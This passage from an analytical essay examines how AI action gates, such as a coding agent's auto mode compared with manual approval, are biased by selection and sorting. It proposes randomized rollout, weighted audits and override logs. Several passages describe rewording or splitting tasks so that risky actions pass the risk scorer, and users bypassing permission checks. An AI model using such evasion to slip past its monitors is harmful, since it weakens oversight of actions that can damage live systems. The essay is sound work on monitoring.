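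The study covers at most the first four years of the scores, and hospitals may have improved their care later. Its measure of illness is crude, because a very sick person may have spent little time in hospital the year before. The evidence of selection is stronger than the evidence on cost. When the researchers compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, the shift of surgery towards healthier patients and the harm to sicker ones remained, but the rise in hospital spending was no longer statistically significant.

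### The limits of risk adjustment

Supporters of published scores can reply that risk adjustment should remove any reason to avoid sick patients. If a surgeon takes patients who are twice as likely to die, the adjusted score allows for twice as many deaths. Comparing reviewers within risk bands uses the same idea.

The adjustment works only if it includes everything the surgeon used to choose patients. Suppose the state's database records whether a patient has diabetes but not how severe it is. A third of diabetic patients have a severe form and an 8 per cent chance of dying after surgery, and the rest have a 2 per cent chance, so the expected death rate for diabetic patients is 4 per cent. A surgeon of average skill who refuses every severe case will have a death rate of 2 per cent among diabetic patients, half the expected rate, and look better than average. An equally skilled surgeon who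 takes on more severe cases, so that they make up half of the diabetic patients, will have a rate of 5 per cent and look worse than average.

Dranove and colleagues give two more reasons why surgeons might still avoid sick patients. Skill probably matters more in difficult cases, so a weak surgeon can look like a better one by treating only easy cases. Each surgeon also operates on so few patients that chance affects the score, and very sick patients make the score more variable. A surgeon may fear the damage from a few unlucky deaths more than they value the benefit of a few lucky survivals.

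The same limits apply to an AI gate. If the operator sends actions to people strictly according to the recorded score, comparing results within narrow bands of that score largely corrects for sorting. If reviewers can also choose from the queue, they may skip commands that look confusing or touch an unfamiliar system. Those who do will have better figures within every band. The operator can prevent this by assigning cases at random within each band.

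Keeping individual figures private may also reduce selection. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality* (2012), a blog post, argues that surgeons have less reason to select patients when the public can't see their scores. But it concludes that report cards improve quality only when they are public, so privacy may also remove some of the pressure to do better.

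### Selection around AI gates

There is little evidence of selection around AI gates, and most of it comes from usage figures and customer accounts that Anthropic collected for other purposes. To avoid interruptions, 62 per cent of Claude Code users have either switched off permission prompts or allowed shell commands to run without them. The company Gusto adopted auto mode because repeated prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing permission checks entirely.

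Auto mode can also move risky actions into other channels. It never approves sending code or secrets outside, so if a user switches to manual approval to do that, any resulting harm will count against manual approval. If the user runs the command themselves, the harm won't appear in the agent's records at all. Anthropic doesn't report how often users do either, or how often they split a task into smaller ones that each pass the check.

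Splitting or rewording tasks could make both channels look worse at once. In the running example, suppose users reword half of the 900 actions with a 1 per cent chance of harm, so that the scorer places them in the safest band even though they are just as dangerous as before. The harm rate among automated actions rises from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent, because the reworded actions are riskier than the rest. The rate among reviewed actions also rises, from 0.57 to 0.79 per cent, because the actions that left were safer than the average reviewed action. The total number of harmful actions rises from 14.7 to 17.9 a week, although neither the reviewers nor the agent has changed.

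An operator would need to audit the outcomes of about 100,000 actions before the change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise from 0.10 to 0.14 per cent. But the number of actions in the middle band would fall from 900 to 450 a week, which is easy to notice. Counting the actions in each band takes almost no effort, and an operator can use the counts to detect selection long before it shows in the harm rates.

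At release gates, developers decide which channel a model goes to. For example, OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Such a restriction may reduce harm, but it also removes the riskiest use from the public figures. Suppose a developer has two public models, each used for a million sessions a week, and one causes 2 incidents a week while the other causes 10. The public rate is 6 incidents per million sessions. If the developer restricts the more dangerous model to employees and selected customers, who use it just as much, the public rate falls to 2 but the weekly total is still 12. Outsiders can judge the restriction only if the developer also reports incidents from internal and restricted use.

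### Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions

Anthropic's comparison of manual approval with auto mode could be affected by both sorting and selection. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, the company found serious unrequested harm in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. It presents this as evidence that auto mode leads to fewer harmful actions.

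Nobody randomly assigned users or tasks to the two modes. Anyone who follows Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems will do the most dangerous work under manual approval, and Anthropic's category of serious harm starts with damage to live systems.

Suppose such harm occurs only in sessions that touch a live system, and in 10 per cent of those sessions in either mode. If 63 per cent of the flagged manual sessions and 24 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions touched a live system, the rates of harm would be exactly 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Anthropic found a gap at every level of severity it tested, so live systems probably don't explain all of it. But differences in users or task difficulty could affect milder harm too.

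Looking only at flagged sessions can also make one mode seem safer when both are equally safe. Suppose each mode has 100,000 sessions, with serious harm in 63, and the safety systems flag all the harmful sessions plus some harmless ones. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, the harm rates among flagged sessions are again 6.3 and 2.4 per cent. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode or how many there were in total, so readers can't check whether something like this happened.

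The bias could also make auto mode look less safe than it is, because auto mode lets Claude work for longer without interruption and a longer session has more opportunities for something to go wrong. If the auto mode sessions were longer, a comparison per action would favour auto mode even more. The figures are compatible with auto mode being much safer, slightly safer or no safer than manual approval, so they add little to the case for it.

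The experiment with paid testers is better evidence because it compared people and auto mode on the same dangerous commands, so differences in case mix can't explain the gap. The experiment may have other weaknesses.

Anthropic's productivity figure needs the same caution as its flagged sessions. Among business customers that have adopted auto mode, people who use it submit about 25 per cent more finished code changes. The mode may well save time, but people who write a lot of code also have the most to gain from turning it on, so they may account for some of the difference.

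When the default changed in August, Anthropic could have made a better comparison by randomly choosing which accounts got the new default first, then comparing harm across all sessions in the two groups. It should have kept each account in its original group even if the user later switched modes, as the MASAI researchers did with women whose examinations ended up in the wrong reading procedure. Otherwise, users who switched would bring selection back into the comparison. An operator with a few hundred staff could do the same on a smaller scale when introducing a gate, but serious harm would be too rare to compare, so it might detect differences only in mistaken blocks and delays.

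### Auditing both sides of the threshold

An operator needs to examine a sample of actions from both sides of the threshold. Reports of harm aren't enough, because people investigate some channels more than others and may never notice certain kinds of damage. The sample should be random within each risk band, and neither the reviewers nor the agent should know which actions it will include.

To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.1 per cent of automated actions are harmful, the auditors have to examine about 3,000 actions and find no harm. If the true rate were 0.1 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. At $4 each, these checks would cost $12,000, and a careful audit will probably cost more than an ordinary review. Checking 300 a week spreads the cost over ten weeks, but the mix of cases may change in that time.

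An audit can support continued automation even if it finds some harm. In the running example, 0.1 per cent of the automated actions are harmful, so a sample of 3,000 will contain about three harmful ones. If it contains three, the operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below about 0.26 per cent. That is under the 0.29 per cent threshold for sending actions to people, so the operator can leave this band automated.

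These calculations assume that the auditors notice every harmful action. If they catch only 70 per cent, they need a clean sample of about 4,300 to rule out a rate of 0.1 per cent. Because harm is rare in the automated channel, the auditors may catch a smaller share of it than the ordinary reviewers do. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could regularly add known cases to radiologists' work to measure how many the radiologists miss. An operator can test its auditors in the same way, using harmless copies of dangerous actions.

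Auditors should also re-examine the actions sent to reviewers, both approved and stopped. They can sometimes find out what a stopped action would have done by running it in a disposable copy of the system. If the reviewers in the example wrongly stop 5 per cent of harmless actions, they stop about 62 actions a week in total, which is few enough for an auditor to check them all.

Many operators will want to check a larger share of the risky actions than of the safe ones, and they then have to weight the results. Suppose auditors check one in 30 automated actions and one in five reviewed actions for ten weeks. They would expect to find 3 harmful actions among 3,000 automated ones and 38 among 2,000 reviewed ones, counting those that the reviewers stopped. Without weighting, the share of the agent's actions that are harmful would appear to be 41 in 5,000, or 0.82 per cent. The correct figure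 is 280 in 100,000, or 0.28 per cent, which they get by counting each automated case 30 times and each reviewed case five times.

The operator also needs a log of every override, with the original score, the versions of the scorer and threshold, the person's reasons and the outcome. The log should record when a user changes mode after a block or runs the blocked command by hand. Without these records, a blocked action can be carried out another way and cause harm without anyone connecting the harm to the block.

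The score needs checking whenever the mix of cases changes, including when the gate is first used on real cases. The developers of the mammography system had calibrated it to put about a tenth of examinations at each score. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, only 7.2 per cent of the scored group got a 10, while 21 per cent got a 1. A clinic that had hired enough radiologists to double-read a tenth of its examinations would have had more than it needed.

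A new version of the scorer can also move cases across the threshold. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of the mammography system on past examinations. The older version gave a score of 10 to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. With the same threshold, the share of these cancers left to a single reader would fall by about half, so single readers would find fewer cancers even if they were just as careful. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45 per cent of interval cancers, which screening had missed, so an audit restricted to high scores would leave out more than half of them.

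When recalibrating the scorer, the operator should use the weighted random sample, not just the cases that people reviewed. In the example, 1.9 per cent of reviewed actions are harmful, compared with 0.28 per cent of all actions. A scorer recalibrated on the reviewed cases alone could overstate the risk of ordinary actions almost sevenfold and send far too many of them for human review.
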